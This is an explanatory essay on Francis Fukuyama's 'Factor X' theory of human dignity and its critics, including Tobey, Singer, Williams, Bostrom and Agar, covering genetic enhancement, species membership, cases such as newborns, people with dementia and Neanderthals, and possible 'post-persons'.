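# Fukuyama's "Factor X": human dignity, posthumans and the moral status of AI

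## What Factor X is and what it is meant to do

Factor X is the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama's name for a quality that he thinks all human beings share and that entitles each of them to equal respect. He introduced it in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), a book on the political consequences of biotechnology. He argues that new drugs, longer lives and above all genetic engineering could change human nature, and that the state should regulate the technology because equal rights depend on that nature. The book gives only a few pages to computers, but later readers have drawn out what its theory of equal rights implies for artificial minds.

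Moral status is the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. It may come in degrees, and most people would give a dog some and a stone none. Fukuyama's Factor X is a theory about dignity in the sense of a moral standing that entitles its holder to a basic level of respect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this human dignity and distinguishes it from dignity as a quality. Human dignity is the ground of full moral status, and people usually assume that all normal human persons have it equally. Dignity as a quality is a kind of excellence or nobility, which some people have more of than others. A man who grovels before his boss may lose some dignity as a quality without losing any human dignity.

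### From the end of history to biotechnology

Fukuyama was already famous for arguing, in the 1989 essay "The End of History?" and a 1992 book, that liberal democracy had no serious rival left as a form of government. "History" here means the long development of political systems, not events in general, and it could end if countries converged on a system that satisfied the deepest human wants. Walker explains in *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*, written to prepare for an interview with Fukuyama, that two forces drive this development. One is modern science, which makes countries richer and better armed, so none can risk falling behind. The other is the struggle for recognition, the wish to have others acknowledge one's worth, which Fukuyama traces to *thymos*, Plato's word for the spirited part of the soul. Aristocratic societies divided people into masters and slaves,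 whereas liberal democracy recognises its citizens as equals by granting them rights. In his 2026 conversation with Mounk, *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama still says that recognition drives progress more than material interest does.

On this account, the rivals failed because they went against human nature. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in May 2002, Fukuyama used Marx as his example. Marx expected people to feel altruism toward the whole species, but they feel it mostly for kin and a narrow circle of friends. The regimes that abolished private property and subordinated the family to the state conflicted with this tendency.

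Looking back in 1999, Fukuyama himself wrote that the theory's "true weakness" lay in natural science, as The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again* reports. He argued that history could not end while science went on, and that science was about to abolish what the philosopher Alexandre Kojève had called "mankind as such". The social engineers of the twentieth century had crude tools, such as labour camps and propaganda, that left human nature unchanged, but a planner who understood the brain and the genome might change people to suit the plan.

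Fukuyama's picture of that danger comes from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Its citizens are healthy and content, and they have no families, unrequited longings or difficult moral choices. Because nobody suffers, anyone who objects to this world needs a reason other than suffering. Fukuyama says whether they are right depends on how important human nature is as a source of values.

The end-of-history argument cannot supply that reason. If liberal democracy is the best system because it satisfies human beings as they are, a changed humanity might be better off under another system, and it is hard to see why anyone should mourn liberal democracy. Walker raises this difficulty and thinks Fukuyama's account of rights partly answers it. That seems right. Fukuyama needs human nature to determine what people deserve as well as which governments last.

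### Why rights should rest on human nature

Rights could come from God, from law and custom, or from nature, and Fukuyama chooses nature. He sets God aside for the practical reason that political consensus on religious questions is extremely hard to reach (p. 111 of the book, cited by Walker). He rejects law and custom because they vary from place to place, so they yield no universal rights, and someone who relies on them has no ground for condemning another society's practices (p. 113). In a June 2001 lecture, summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Biotechnology Revolution* (2001), he said that nobody can assign rights to a creature without understanding substantively what that creature is.

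Fukuyama applies the same method to animals. Daniel Tobey's *What's Really Wrong with Genetic Enhancement*, a law journal article that examines the book closely, quotes him on page 146 as saying that whether an animal has a right not to suffer unduly depends on what is typical for its species. A creature that can anticipate pain has a stronger claim than one that cannot. Dogs have no right to vote because they have no capacities that would give that right any point.

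William Schulz, then head of Amnesty International USA, thought it unnecessary to ground human rights in human nature. In *The Ground and Nature of Human Rights*, an exchange in the magazine *The National Interest*, he argued that conceptions of human nature have shifted with political power. His example was usury, which the medieval Church, a landholder that needed to borrow, condemned as contrary to nature. When Protestantism brought the lending class to prominence, usury came to be seen as consistent with nature. Schulz would base rights on international agreement instead, since two people can both oppose torture even if one thinks the purpose of life is to reach Heaven and the other thinks it is to avoid boredom.

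Fukuyama answered that agreement cannot be the ultimate basis of morality. A man in a crowd that has decided on a lynching does not consult majority opinion about what is right, and the belief that consensus matters is itself a moral belief that needs support. He also argued from the history of human rights, which began in the Christian and Enlightenment West and have spread well beyond it. He reasoned that the spread must be due to Western power, some mass delusion, or the values' appeal to aspirations that people have everywhere. He chose the last explanation and inferred "a commonly shared human essence".

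The second half of this reply is weaker than the first. Robin Fox, an anthropologist in the same exchange, pointed out that governments often sign lists of rights that their people do not accept, so agreement on rights is less widespread than it appears from treaties. Where people do agree, as they may about torture, a shared aversion to pain would explain it. Many animals have that aversion too, so an essence that sets human beings apart has to include much more.

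Another logical objection, usually credited to David Hume, is that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Borrowing from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, Fukuyama replies (pages 115 to 125 of the book) that words such as "wanting", "needing", "pleasure" and "health" bridge the two, because they describe facts about people that also give them reasons to act. If a woman needs water, for example, that fact bears on what she should do.

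A second form of the objection accepts that moral conclusions can be drawn from human nature but holds that some of them would be unacceptable. If human beings are violent by nature, for example, violence would seem to be right. Fukuyama replies that there is "no simple translation of human nature into human rights". People also have a natural propensity to control violence, and by reasoning philosophically about human ends they can see that some natural tendencies deserve priority over others. This reasoning also rules out some political orders, such as tyranny, as unjust.

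Tobey finds this too weak. The collapse of communism may show that a system is too demanding for people, but many arrangements that do not collapse are still wrong, and the theory offers little help in identifying them. The argument from MacIntyre is also incomplete. It explains how a person's needs give her reasons to act, but not why her needs should bind a stranger, or bind him as much as his own needs do. Fukuyama needs a further premise about the equal worth of the two people, which Factor X is supposed to provide.

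### The argument in steps

The core of the book then runs as follows.

1. Modern politics demands equal recognition for every human being.
2. The demand makes sense only if some quality worthy of respect remains when one strips away a person's accidental traits. Fukuyama calls that quality Factor X.
3. Human rights rest on Factor X. All human beings have it and other creatures lack it.
4. Biotechnology can disrupt the human nature in which Factor X consists, and with it the rights.
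5. The state should therefore allow biotechnology for therapy and restrict it for enhancement, meaning the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what treating disease requires.

In the second step, Fukuyama writes that *if* all human beings are equal in dignity, X must be something they all possess (p. 150). He starts from equality and works back to what it requires. This shows readers who already believe in equal dignity what that belief commits them to, but it gives doubters no reason to accept it until someone identifies X independently, which is why Tobey charges Fukuyama with arguing in a circle.

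The fourth step depends on treating equality as a matter of fact. Fukuyama quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that the mass of mankind was not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few booted and spurred to ride them. In his Carnegie Council talk, he said that white men with property once denied rights to women and African-Americans because they believed these groups lacked the intelligence or the emotional character for them, and that rights expanded as people found this belief to be false. But if parents could buy genetic advantages for their descendants, Jefferson's remark might stop being true. Fukuyama says he does not want to disrupt "the unity or the continuity of human nature" (p. 172). Unity means that people resemble one another, and continuity means that each generation resembles those before it. The rulers in *Brave New World* disrupt both by breeding people into castes,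 none of which resembles the humanity of the past.

The fifth step needs a line between therapy and enhancement. Removing the gene for Huntington's disease is clearly therapy, and breeding for musical talent is clearly enhancement. Fukuyama's own discussion of Ritalin shows how much falls between the two. Doctors prescribe it for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which he describes as the far end of a normal range of restlessness. Some children cannot function without the drug, while others take it because their parents and teachers are busy. He concedes that the line is fuzzy but replies that regulators draw fuzzy lines all the time. That is a fair point about regulation, but it does not show that crossing the line affects Factor X, since a slightly more attentive child is presumably still a whole human being.

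Someone could accept the last two steps without Fukuyama's view of rights. Tobey observes that nearly every mainstream moral theory gives human beings special consideration, so a technology that blurred the boundary between humans and other beings would also trouble people who believe rights come from God or from law. Fukuyama therefore defended a more controversial position than his warning required. He hoped it would explain why the boundary falls where it does.

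### The two parts of the definition

Fukuyama describes Factor X as what remains when a person's race, sex, culture, talents and wealth are taken away, "the most basic meaning of what it is to be human". He writes that one may "cook, eat, torture, enslave, or render the carcass of any creature" without Factor X, but that doing so to a human being is a crime against humanity (p. 150). The remark about torture is hard to reconcile with his view that animals have some claim not to suffer, so he presumably means that only Factor X confers the full set of protections.

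Fukuyama defines Factor X on page 171, in a passage that Tobey and Walker both reproduce. He lists the faculties that philosophers have proposed as the ground of dignity: moral choice, reason, language, sociability, sentience, emotions and consciousness. He says Factor X consists in all of these "coming together in a human whole" and cannot be reduced to any one of them. In the second part of the definition, he says that every member of the species has "a genetic endowment that allows him or her to become a whole human being".

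No single item on Fukuyama's list separates people from animals, since a chimpanzee is conscious and sociable and may have something like culture. Fukuyama replies that animal consciousness does not combine with human reason, language, moral choice and emotion in a way that could produce politics, art or religion. Requiring the whole combination therefore excludes animals, but it would also exclude infants, because a newborn reasons no better than a chimpanzee. The endowment part of the definition includes infants, since a newborn has inherited what it takes to develop the rest. On this definition, equality rests on what people are able to become. Whether literally every human being has that ability is an empirical question, and a hard one for Fukuyama.

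Fukuyama gives emotion special weight among the faculties, whereas philosophers have usually put reason or moral choice first. On page 169 he says that the full range of human emotions is "at least as important, if not more so", because emotions give rise to purposes, wants, fears and aversions and are therefore the source of human values. This connects the definition to his reply to Hume, in which wanting and needing link "is" to "ought". A being with no emotions would have little basis for moving from one to the other. His emphasis on emotion also explains why *Brave New World* disturbs him, since its people can think and talk well enough but have lost much of the range of human feeling. It also underlies his doubts about machines, which he expects to come close to human intelligence without acquiring human emotions.

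To explain how such a whole arose, Fukuyama accepts evolution but holds that a leap in kind took place somewhere along the way (p. 161). He borrows the phrase "ontological leap" from Pope John Paul II, for whom the leap was God's direct creation of the soul. Fukuyama's own version relies on emergence, the idea that a sufficiently complex system can have properties that its simpler parts lack. He says that the origin of consciousness neither requires nor rules out God's intervention. In *Natural Right and Biotechnology*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, Larry Arnhart complains that this leaves Fukuyama's position unclear, because the Pope explicitly rejected emergence as an account of the human mind.

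Fukuyama needs the leap from animals to humans because he thinks equality is at risk without it. He warns, with Nietzsche, that if humans differ from animals only by degree, some humans may rank above others. Emergence only partly helps with this problem. It can explain how small changes added up to a creature that makes laws and paints caves, but not when that creature acquired full dignity. Walker asks whether Neanderthals and Denisovans would have had Factor X, or some lesser set of rights of their own.

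Arnhart, though broadly sympathetic, also questions Fukuyama about what the whole contains. Arnhart's own book had listed twenty universal human desires, among them caring for children and seeking social rank. Fukuyama declined to adopt the list, saying that such lists are either too general or too specific and that he wanted what is unique to the species. Yet according to Arnhart, all twenty desires appear somewhere in Fukuyama's account. Leaving the list open gives Fukuyama some flexibility, but it also means that nobody can say exactly how much of the whole a technology would have to alter before Factor X was gone.

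### Fukuyama's later statements

In a later afterword to *The End of History and the Last Man*, Fukuyama counted the biological manipulation of human beings among four challenges to liberal democracy, alongside Islam, global governance and failed states, according to BioEdge's *A Bioethics Challenge at the End of History*.

Fukuyama restated the general case in an August 2025 essay, *Bringing Human Nature Back In*. It opens with Socrates' question in the *Republic* about what is true of humans by nature and what is merely customary. Fukuyama writes that societies can reshape their customs, while human nature has a permanence that gives it priority when people ask what human ends are. In his example, Greeks and barbarians spoke different languages but shared the faculty for language. The 2002 definition likewise describes a shared capacity that is expressed in different ways. The appeal to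 permanence is harder to reconcile with the earlier book, whose main warning was that human nature might not be permanent. If human nature has priority because it is fixed, a technology that could rewrite it would weaken its authority as well as change its content.

Fukuyama's memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, appeared in September 2026. According to the publisher's description on Stanford FSI's page for the book, he returns to recognition, *thymos*, trust, identity, human nature, institutions and the Last Man. Factor X is not on that list, so it is unclear from the description whether he uses the term again or only the broader idea behind it.

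## Can a shared human essence ground equal rights?

Factor X must belong to every human being to ground equal rights, and to no other creature to set humans above other animals. Tobey argues that Fukuyama can establish neither part of this claim. Most of Tobey's objections start from passages in which Fukuyama seems to abandon part of it.

### Tobey's objections

Tobey finds Fukuyama's argument circular, and not only because it starts from equality. Fukuyama opens his chapter by using "Factor X" as a provisional name for whatever is special about human beings, and he promises to define it. His final definition leaves the list of faculties open, and Tobey thinks it only restates the claim that human beings are special.

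That criticism is a little unfair, since a list with gaps still tells the reader something. The problem is the word "human". Fukuyama requires human reason, human language and human emotion, which a creature of another species cannot have however well it reasons. Tobey points out that without that word, other creatures could have Factor X, and in one place Fukuyama seems to welcome the idea. He considers whether people would rather enter a moral relationship with a lion that had human speech and emotions or with a human being who had a lion's, and chooses the lion (p. 169).

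Fukuyama also admits that there is "no consensus on a precise definition" of the traits that qualify an individual for rights (p. 175). He offers this as a prudent reason for not being too hierarchical in assigning political rights. Tobey calls the admission staggering. Fukuyama had said that people have rights because they have Factor X, and now he seems to say that they should all have rights because nobody knows exactly what it is. Even a reviewer in The Christian Century who agrees that rights need roots in human nature found Fukuyama's account thin and asked about faith, hope and love. Prudence is a respectable reason for including everyone, but it also gives someone who is unsure which traits matter a reason to be careful with chimpanzees.

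The most damaging objection concerns how Fukuyama fits rights sometimes to what an individual can do and sometimes to what is normal in a group. He writes that an elderly person with Alzheimer's disease has lost the normal ability to reason and therefore "that part of his dignity" that would let him vote or run for office (p. 174). But he also says that "virtually all human beings" share reason, moral choice and the typical range of emotions, and treats this as a basis for universal equality (pp. 174–175). He acknowledges that averages can mislead, remarking that he knows many children who would vote more wisely than their parents, but he thinks group membership is a good enough indicator for practical purposes (pp. 146–147).

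Tobey argues that Fukuyama cannot ground equal rights in either individual ability or the human average. If rights depend on individual ability, people with less ability have fewer rights, which is the aristocracy Fukuyama fears. If rights depend on the average, some people have them only because of what others can do. A rule of thumb is fine for the voting age, since the state cannot examine everyone and a mature seventeen-year-old who is wrongly excluded misses one election, but it is a poor basis for the right not to be enslaved.

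Averaging also requires a choice of group, and Tobey finds no argument for choosing the species. One could average over all mammals, which would lower human protections, or over a single race or religion, which would bring back the discrimination Fukuyama opposes. Gregg (2021), in *Regulating genetic engineering guided by human dignity, not genetic essentialism*, shows how widely biologists and philosophers of biology reject the idea that a species has an inner essence. This weakens the obvious reply that the species is the group whose members share the genetic endowment. Many of them hold that an organism belongs to its species because of its ancestry, whatever its traits. Human beings do form one group on that view, but it is less clear why shared descent should entitle anyone to more respect.

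Tobey also asks what the endowment is a capacity for. If the answer is politics, art and religion, he objects that people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot produce these things and that most other people only observe them. His point about most people is weak, since a child who draws a horse or argues about whose turn it is has begun to take part in art and politics. His point about disability is much harder to answer. Fukuyama also needs to explain why such products should entitle anyone to rights. He comes closest when he stresses their complexity, but Tobey notes that a pattern of viral mutation is complex too, and nobody thinks it has moral claims.

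### A newborn, a person with dementia and a Neanderthal

Fukuyama's definition has two parts, the faculties and the genetic endowment, and in hard cases a being can have one without the other. A newborn lacks most of the faculties and counts because of her endowment, so her standing depends on what she will become. But people do not usually grant a status to someone who only has the potential for it. A medical student will probably become a doctor, but hospitals do not let her operate on that basis. Fukuyama could reply that basic protection is unlike a professional licence, which is plausible but needs an argument.

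A baby with a genetic disorder that will prevent her from ever reasoning or speaking is a harder case. Fukuyama ascribes the endowment to every member of the species. If he means the genes each individual actually has, this baby is a counterexample. If he means the genes humans typically have, he is relying on the group again.

A man with severe dementia once had all the faculties but has lost several. He can still suffer, and he may respond to affection. His genes are much as they were, but they no longer allow him to become a whole human being in Fukuyama's sense. Human genes cannot be enough in any case, since a corpse has them. In a 2025 interview with Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama said that someone with severe Alzheimer's does not have the rights of a younger adult, and gave driving and making independent decisions as examples. Those are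 powers to act, and a court can remove them without weakening the man's claim to care or to protection from cruelty. This suggests that equal dignity could be saved by giving everyone the same protections while letting powers vary with ability. Fukuyama blurs this distinction when he speaks of losing "part" of one's dignity.

Unlike a newborn, an adult Neanderthal might have had most of the faculties, since she made tools and may have had some form of language. But she did not have the genetic endowment of *Homo sapiens*, although many people alive today have Neanderthal ancestors. Walker asked Fukuyama about Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group. Fukuyama said that this "poses a real problem", because people would generally not regard them as human beings. He said the answer depends on which aspects of Factor X one takes most seriously. People would want to protect them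 from suffering, he said, because they would feel pain and tearing babies from their mothers would be a terrible tragedy. He was less sure that they could make the political choices expected of voters. If a proto-human race never developed past the age of seven, he saw a very strong argument against giving it the full set of rights. Walker suggested that such a race might have "Factor X−N", and Fukuyama agreed.

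Fukuyama said that his dog dreams, has preferences and gets angry. He compared dogs to three- or four-year-olds, who have emotions and can suffer but should not vote. He added that many parts of Factor X may not be unique to humans, and that many animals may come close to having them.

Fukuyama concedes a good deal in these answers. In the book, Factor X is a whole that nobody can reduce to its parts. In the interview, he separates the parts and matches each right to the ability that makes it worth having, so that the capacity to suffer supports protection from cruelty and political judgement supports the vote. This is a sensible way to think about rights and fits what he had already written about animals, but it applies to people too. If a whole race that stops developing at seven should have fewer rights, it is hard to see why one human being who stops there should have more, unless belonging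 to the species counts in itself. And if the minimum rights that every human being keeps are based on pain and emotion, dogs have a claim to many of them.

When Walker inferred that more than one set of natural rights could exist at once, Fukuyama replied that this was the problem he saw with genetic engineering. But unwelcome political consequences don't make a view false.

Fukuyama also told Walker that most Asian cultures have nothing like Factor X, because they separate human beings less sharply from the rest of nature. In the book he connects this with a somewhat lower regard for the sanctity of human life, and mentions infanticide and the harvesting of organs from executed prisoners (p. 192). This is a sweeping generalisation, but if it is right, many people have come to value human rights without believing in a human essence, and the demand for equality may depend on that belief less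 than he supposes.

### The charge of speciesism

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks it is a mistake to appeal to species. Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in the 1970s, and Singer popularised it. *Science and Speciesism* explains that Singer uses the word for a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others, which he likens to racism. He argues instead for equal consideration of interests, so that the same pain matters as much in a pig as in a person. This does not require giving pigs the vote, because they have no use for it. Singer also thinks it is usually worse to kill a human being than a mouse, because a human being can plan for the future. But he compares individuals one at a time, and Tobey notes that his theory would have us save a healthy dog over a terminally ill, brain-dead human being, other things being equal.

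Singer does not think human equality needs anything like Factor X. Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, quotes him as saying that equality is "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact". People differ in intelligence and strength, but it does not follow logically that anyone's interests deserve less weight. If Singer is right, the demand for equal respect makes sense without a common underlying quality, and Fukuyama does not need to look for one.

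However, equal consideration gives people less than Fukuyama wants. In *Speciesism and Moral Status*, Singer (2009) argues that people with profound cognitive disabilities do not have greater cognitive capacities than many animals. He concludes that people should replace the belief in the equal value of human life with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals. Singer thus accepts the ranking among human beings that Fukuyama warned might follow from giving up Factor X. The risk of that outcome is not evidence that Factor X exists.

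The bioethicist Ruth Macklin would drop the word "dignity" too, since she thinks it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate she provoked, finds that some critics misread her while others argued forcefully that the word means more than that. Someone might want a broader meaning because a newborn has no autonomy to respect. Suzy Killmister defends dignity but defines it as the capacity to uphold one's principles, so on her account infants deserve moral consideration but do not have dignity. *Dignity as recognition respect* discusses her view in connection with three gravely ill infants.

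### Rational nature

Human exceptionalism is the view that human beings have a moral standing that other animals lack. Lee and George (2008) give the version that would help Fukuyama most in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, written for the President's Council on Bioethics, on which Fukuyama had served. They argue that the capacity to suffer and interests both come in degrees, so anyone who bases moral worth on them must rank people. A genius with rich and complex interests would count for more than an ordinary person. And if a young rat had a slightly worse toothache than a child, they say, Singer would have to treat the rat rather than the child. They conclude that equal worth must depend on the kind of thing one is, which does not vary by degree.

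For Lee and George, a person is a being with a rational nature, meaning natural capacities to think in concepts and choose freely. These capacities take months or years to develop, and illness or injury may block them for good, but on this view every human being has them from the start. They compare moral worth to mortality. Animals differ in how well they can hide in a wood, but all are equally mortal because mortality comes with being an animal. Full moral worth comes with being a person in the same way, however clever or dull the person is.

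Lee and George connect rationality to morality through the Golden Rule. A woman who pursues her own good demands that other rational agents respect it, whereas she can only hope that the weather will not harm her. To be consistent, she must respect their good too. Lee and George extend this to beings who are only potentially rational, such as infants. That step is open to question, since an infant cannot yet make such a demand or respond to one.

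This account handles all three cases. The newborn and the man with dementia each have full worth because of what they are, so Lee and George don't need a group average. They also hold that being human is sufficient for full worth but is not the criterion for it. If another species, such as Neanderthals, turned out to be rational, people would owe its members the same full respect, which answers Tobey's question about why the human group is special.

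Lee and George conclude that abortion and embryo-destructive research violate a right to life, because embryos have the same nature as adults. They also refer to a "non-material aspect" of human beings and argue that some choices are not determined by anything that happened beforehand. Fukuyama wanted an argument that people of different beliefs could share, but many of them would reject these claims. Evolution raises a further difficulty, because if a rational nature does not come in degrees, some prehistoric child had one even though her parents did not.

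A baby who will never be able to reason also remains a problem for grounding equal rights in a shared human essence. Lee (2017), in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject of Rights*, responds to the objection that radically impaired human beings lack a rational nature, which he describes as a nature oriented to conceptual thought and deliberate choice. A being might have this orientation and never fulfil it. But if the only evidence that the baby has it is that her parents are human, the argument still depends on species membership.

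### Loyalty to human beings

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that favouring human beings needs no justification beyond their being human. In *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published after his death, he argues that human beings are important to one another, and that the universe has no point of view from which they could be important or unimportant. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help just because those inside are human, without asking how well they can reason.

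Williams denies that this resembles racism. Few racists offered race as a sufficient reason for anything. When they had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims helped keep the system going. "It's a human being" works as a reason without any such support. He also observes that the only question about other animals is how human beings should treat them, because animals cannot argue back, and that a white man who thinks of black people that way is already prejudiced.

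Williams in turn asks Singer why self-awareness and rationality should count morally when being human does not. Singer answers that suffering is what ultimately matters. Williams replies that nobody could feel all the world's suffering as vividly as their own, and that anyone who did and acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. He thinks people can and should extend their sympathy to animals, but as part of a human outlook.

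This defence avoids several of Tobey's objections. Williams needs no list of essential traits, and both the newborn and the man with dementia are plainly human beings. He also need not accept Lee and George's conclusion about embryos, because he thinks a human embryo is not yet a human being. He repeats the philosopher Jonathan Glover's remark that someone promised a chicken dinner would have grounds to complain if he were served an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

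Williams gives up making any claim that outsiders would have to accept. A Neanderthal who could argue her case would resemble the intelligent aliens he imagines at the end of the lecture. He says that anyone who asked only how to treat those aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem. Loyalty to one's own species would not settle how the two sides should live together. Williams concedes that group loyalty often goes with lies and violence, and that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals. Julian Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Grau defends Williams against both objections in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

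Loyalty to the species does not establish equality within it either, since a person can care about all human beings and still rank some above others. Williams's argument about racism is more useful to Fukuyama. If nobody can give a true and relevant reason for treating some people as lesser, we should treat everyone as equals. Fukuyama's own account of how women and African-Americans won their rights follows this pattern without requiring Factor X. But the argument holds only while no such reason exists, and a technology that created large inherited differences between people might supply one.

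## Would enhanced people undermine equal dignity?

Fukuyama fears that biotechnology will give some people a true and relevant reason to rank themselves above others. In *Our Posthuman Future*, he grants that human beings need not all be the same to have rights, but says they must be the same "in some one critical respect" (p. 153) to have equal rights. If nobody can find that common ground, he argues, there is no reason not to discriminate.

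He takes the rest of the argument from Nietzsche (p. 155). He expects a return to a much more hierarchical society if people can no longer draw a red line around the whole of humanity. If humans shade gradually into other animals, he argues, "there is a continuum within the type human as well". Belief in God or nature would no longer restrain the strong. Everyone else, having lost their higher goals, would ask only for health and safety, which their rulers might be glad to provide.

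Fukuyama could mean that such a hierarchy would be justified, or only that people would come to accept it. He does not separate these claims, and they need different evidence.

A continuous range of abilities would not by itself justify a hierarchy of dignity. Fukuyama mentions that water freezes abruptly at 32 degrees Fahrenheit (p. 163), although temperature changes smoothly. Water at 50 degrees is no less liquid than water at 90. Beings past a certain point could likewise have equal dignity even if their abilities varied continuously. Enhanced people would also be further from animals than anyone is now, so they would not blur the line between people and animals as a human-chimpanzee hybrid would.

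### How a genetic upper class might form

Fukuyama points out that the talents a child inherits now depend on a "genetic lottery", for the rich as for everyone else (pp. 156–157). Wealthy parents often have children who lack talent or drive. If parents could choose their children's genes, they could pass on intelligence, beauty and perhaps even diligence along with their money. These traits, which now occur throughout the population, would become concentrated in particular social groups.

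Fukuyama expects attitudes to change too. Many successful people think they were lucky and sympathise with those who were not. People whose parents selected their genes might think they deserved their success, and in time might see themselves as a different kind of creature. They would be wrong to think they deserved it, since a child no more earns her parents' choices than she earns good luck, but people who inherit fortunes make the same mistake.

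The geneticist Lee Silver imagined a future in which a class he calls the GenRich improve their children until they form a separate species. Silver favours genetic engineering but is horrified by this outcome. Fukuyama replies that someone who denies a common human essence has no possible grounds for objecting to it (p. 154). This is too strong, because Silver could agree with Singer that the interests of unenhanced people deserve equal weight whatever their abilities.

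Two years after the book, *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers to name the world's most dangerous idea. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, chose the view that people should be free to improve human nature by technology. He wrote that equality might be its first victim, and asked what rights enhanced people would claim and what rights they would have compared with the people left behind. He also asked whether anyone could risk not following once some people had moved ahead. He thought the problem would be worse for people in poor countries, who probably could not get the technology.

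By 2025 Fukuyama had a clearer idea of how the division might come about. He told Walker, in *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that elites might separate themselves genetically, as they already do by education and social status. He thought this more likely than anyone breeding a race of slaves on purpose, which he did not expect. He compared the separation to the Middle Ages, when bad nutrition left poor people shorter and less mentally developed than aristocrats, and the visible difference reinforced the belief that the classes needed different political standing. If biotechnology produced the same result, he expected a call for "different classes of rights".

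Very few people have been born with edited genes that they could pass on to their descendants. In the interview, Walker counted three, all born in China after editing with the tool CRISPR, two in 2018 and one in 2019. Fukuyama said the barriers to such experiments were still fairly high, but he expected more experiments because this was an obvious path for somebody with a lot of money and ambition.

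### Bostrom's three assumptions

In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) replied to Fukuyama's essay the year it appeared. He thinks the essay depends on three assumptions: humans have a unique essence, only beings with that essence can have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights, and enhancement would eliminate it. He doubts that the essence exists, because the human gene pool is always changing, but he sets that doubt aside and attacks the other two assumptions.

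He imagines a visitor from outer space who is conscious and capable of moral choice. He says we would surely not deny her moral status because she lacked a human essence, and that it would be just as wrong to take legal rights away from people who had altered their own biology. Fukuyama's preference for the talking lion suggests that he may disagree with this less than Bostrom supposes.

Bostrom then argues that only a very broad definition of the essence is defensible, such as the capacity for moral agency. A longer life or a better memory would not take that capacity away and might even extend it. Fukuyama can reject this definition, because he thinks the full range of human emotions matters at least as much as moral choice. Bostrom's list of enhancements includes more control over emotions. People who used it to rid themselves of grief and jealousy might remain moral agents without being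 whole human beings in Fukuyama's sense. In his essay, Fukuyama says that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either. But this reply works only for changes to the emotions, so it gives no reason to forbid a better memory.

### Would enhancement touch Factor X at all?

A further difficulty for Fukuyama is his own claim, in his essay, that all people share an essence that "dwarfs" their differences in skin colour, beauty "and even intelligence". If this essence outweighs the difference in intelligence between Einstein and an ordinary person, it is unclear why it would not outweigh a somewhat larger one. If a larger difference would matter, then intelligence was relevant all along, and people are equal now only because their intelligence happens to be similar enough.

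Tobey makes a similar argument against the book. If Factor X exists and gives everyone rights, making some people more talented does not affect it, because talents are not part of it. Unequal access to enhancement may still be unfair, but Factor X does not explain why. If scientists created a hybrid animal with all the relevant faculties, we would naturally conclude that it had rights too. Tobey adds that enhancement might make people more alike. Cosmetic surgery already moves people towards a few ideals of beauty, and someone who wanted to preserve the unity of human nature would have to count such convergence in favour of enhancement.

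Fukuyama's better case concerns emotion. He thinks people will be tempted to make themselves less aggressive, more sociable, more compliant and less depressed (p. 172), and that without suffering there would be no sympathy, courage or solidarity. Since sympathy holds the human community together, losing it could endanger rights. Tobey takes this seriously but replies that a technology able to reduce suffering could presumably reduce aggression too, which might make people more inclined to respect one another. He suspects that Fukuyama is really troubled by the loss of depth in human life. Tobey himself opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks it would erode people's most basic sources of meaning. He treats whether people would keep their rights as a separate question.

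Fukuyama could escape the difficulty by saying that the essence outweighs the differences we see today but might not outweigh enormous ones. He would then have to explain how a person could become so superior that she no longer counted as anyone's equal.

### Could anyone rank above a person?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhancing people could not raise their moral status. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, sets out Buchanan's position before arguing against it. For Buchanan, a person is a being with practical rationality, who can hold others accountable and answer to them. He treats this capacity as a threshold, so how well someone uses it makes no difference to her moral status. A sheep given a human mind would become a person, but a person made far more rational would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

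Agar accepts that there is a threshold for personhood but thinks there could be another one above it. Students in a language school's intermediate Spanish class can differ a good deal in ability and still belong there, but a student who improves enough moves up. Similarly, all human beings who meet the standard for personhood could have the same moral status, as Buchanan says, while beings with vastly greater powers, whom Agar calls post-persons, could have a higher one.

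If persons are already inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them to benefit others, it is hard to see what more a post-person could be entitled to. Agar takes his answer from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks inviolability has degrees. It may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop a meltdown that would destroy a town. If so, sacrificing a person is very hard to justify but not impossible, and there could be beings whose sacrifice would be even harder to justify.

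Agar admits that he cannot say what would make someone a post-person. He expects this, because if the qualification is a way of reasoning, anyone who really understood it could reason that way and would already qualify. He compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which a student does not really understand unless she can work through the key steps of the proof. He instead offers an inductive argument. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Practical reasoning can improve without limit, so he thinks it unlikely that moral status stops rising at our level.

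This argument is weaker than it looks. Sheep differ from rocks in being able to suffer, and people differ from sheep in being able to ask for reasons and give them. Each of these steps adds a new kind of capacity, whereas a faster or more accurate reasoner has more of a capacity that people already have. There may be some further capacity that we cannot imagine, but three examples do little to show that there is.

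If Agar is right, however, the danger is worse than Fukuyama feared. Fukuyama worries that posthumans, descendants of ours with fundamentally different capacities, might enslave people. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people exactly as they deserve, and he still expects terrible results. Humans perform painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and would not put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for a Parkinson's drug. Post-persons might be entitled to use us in the same way, and we would make good models of their illnesses because they would have developed from us.

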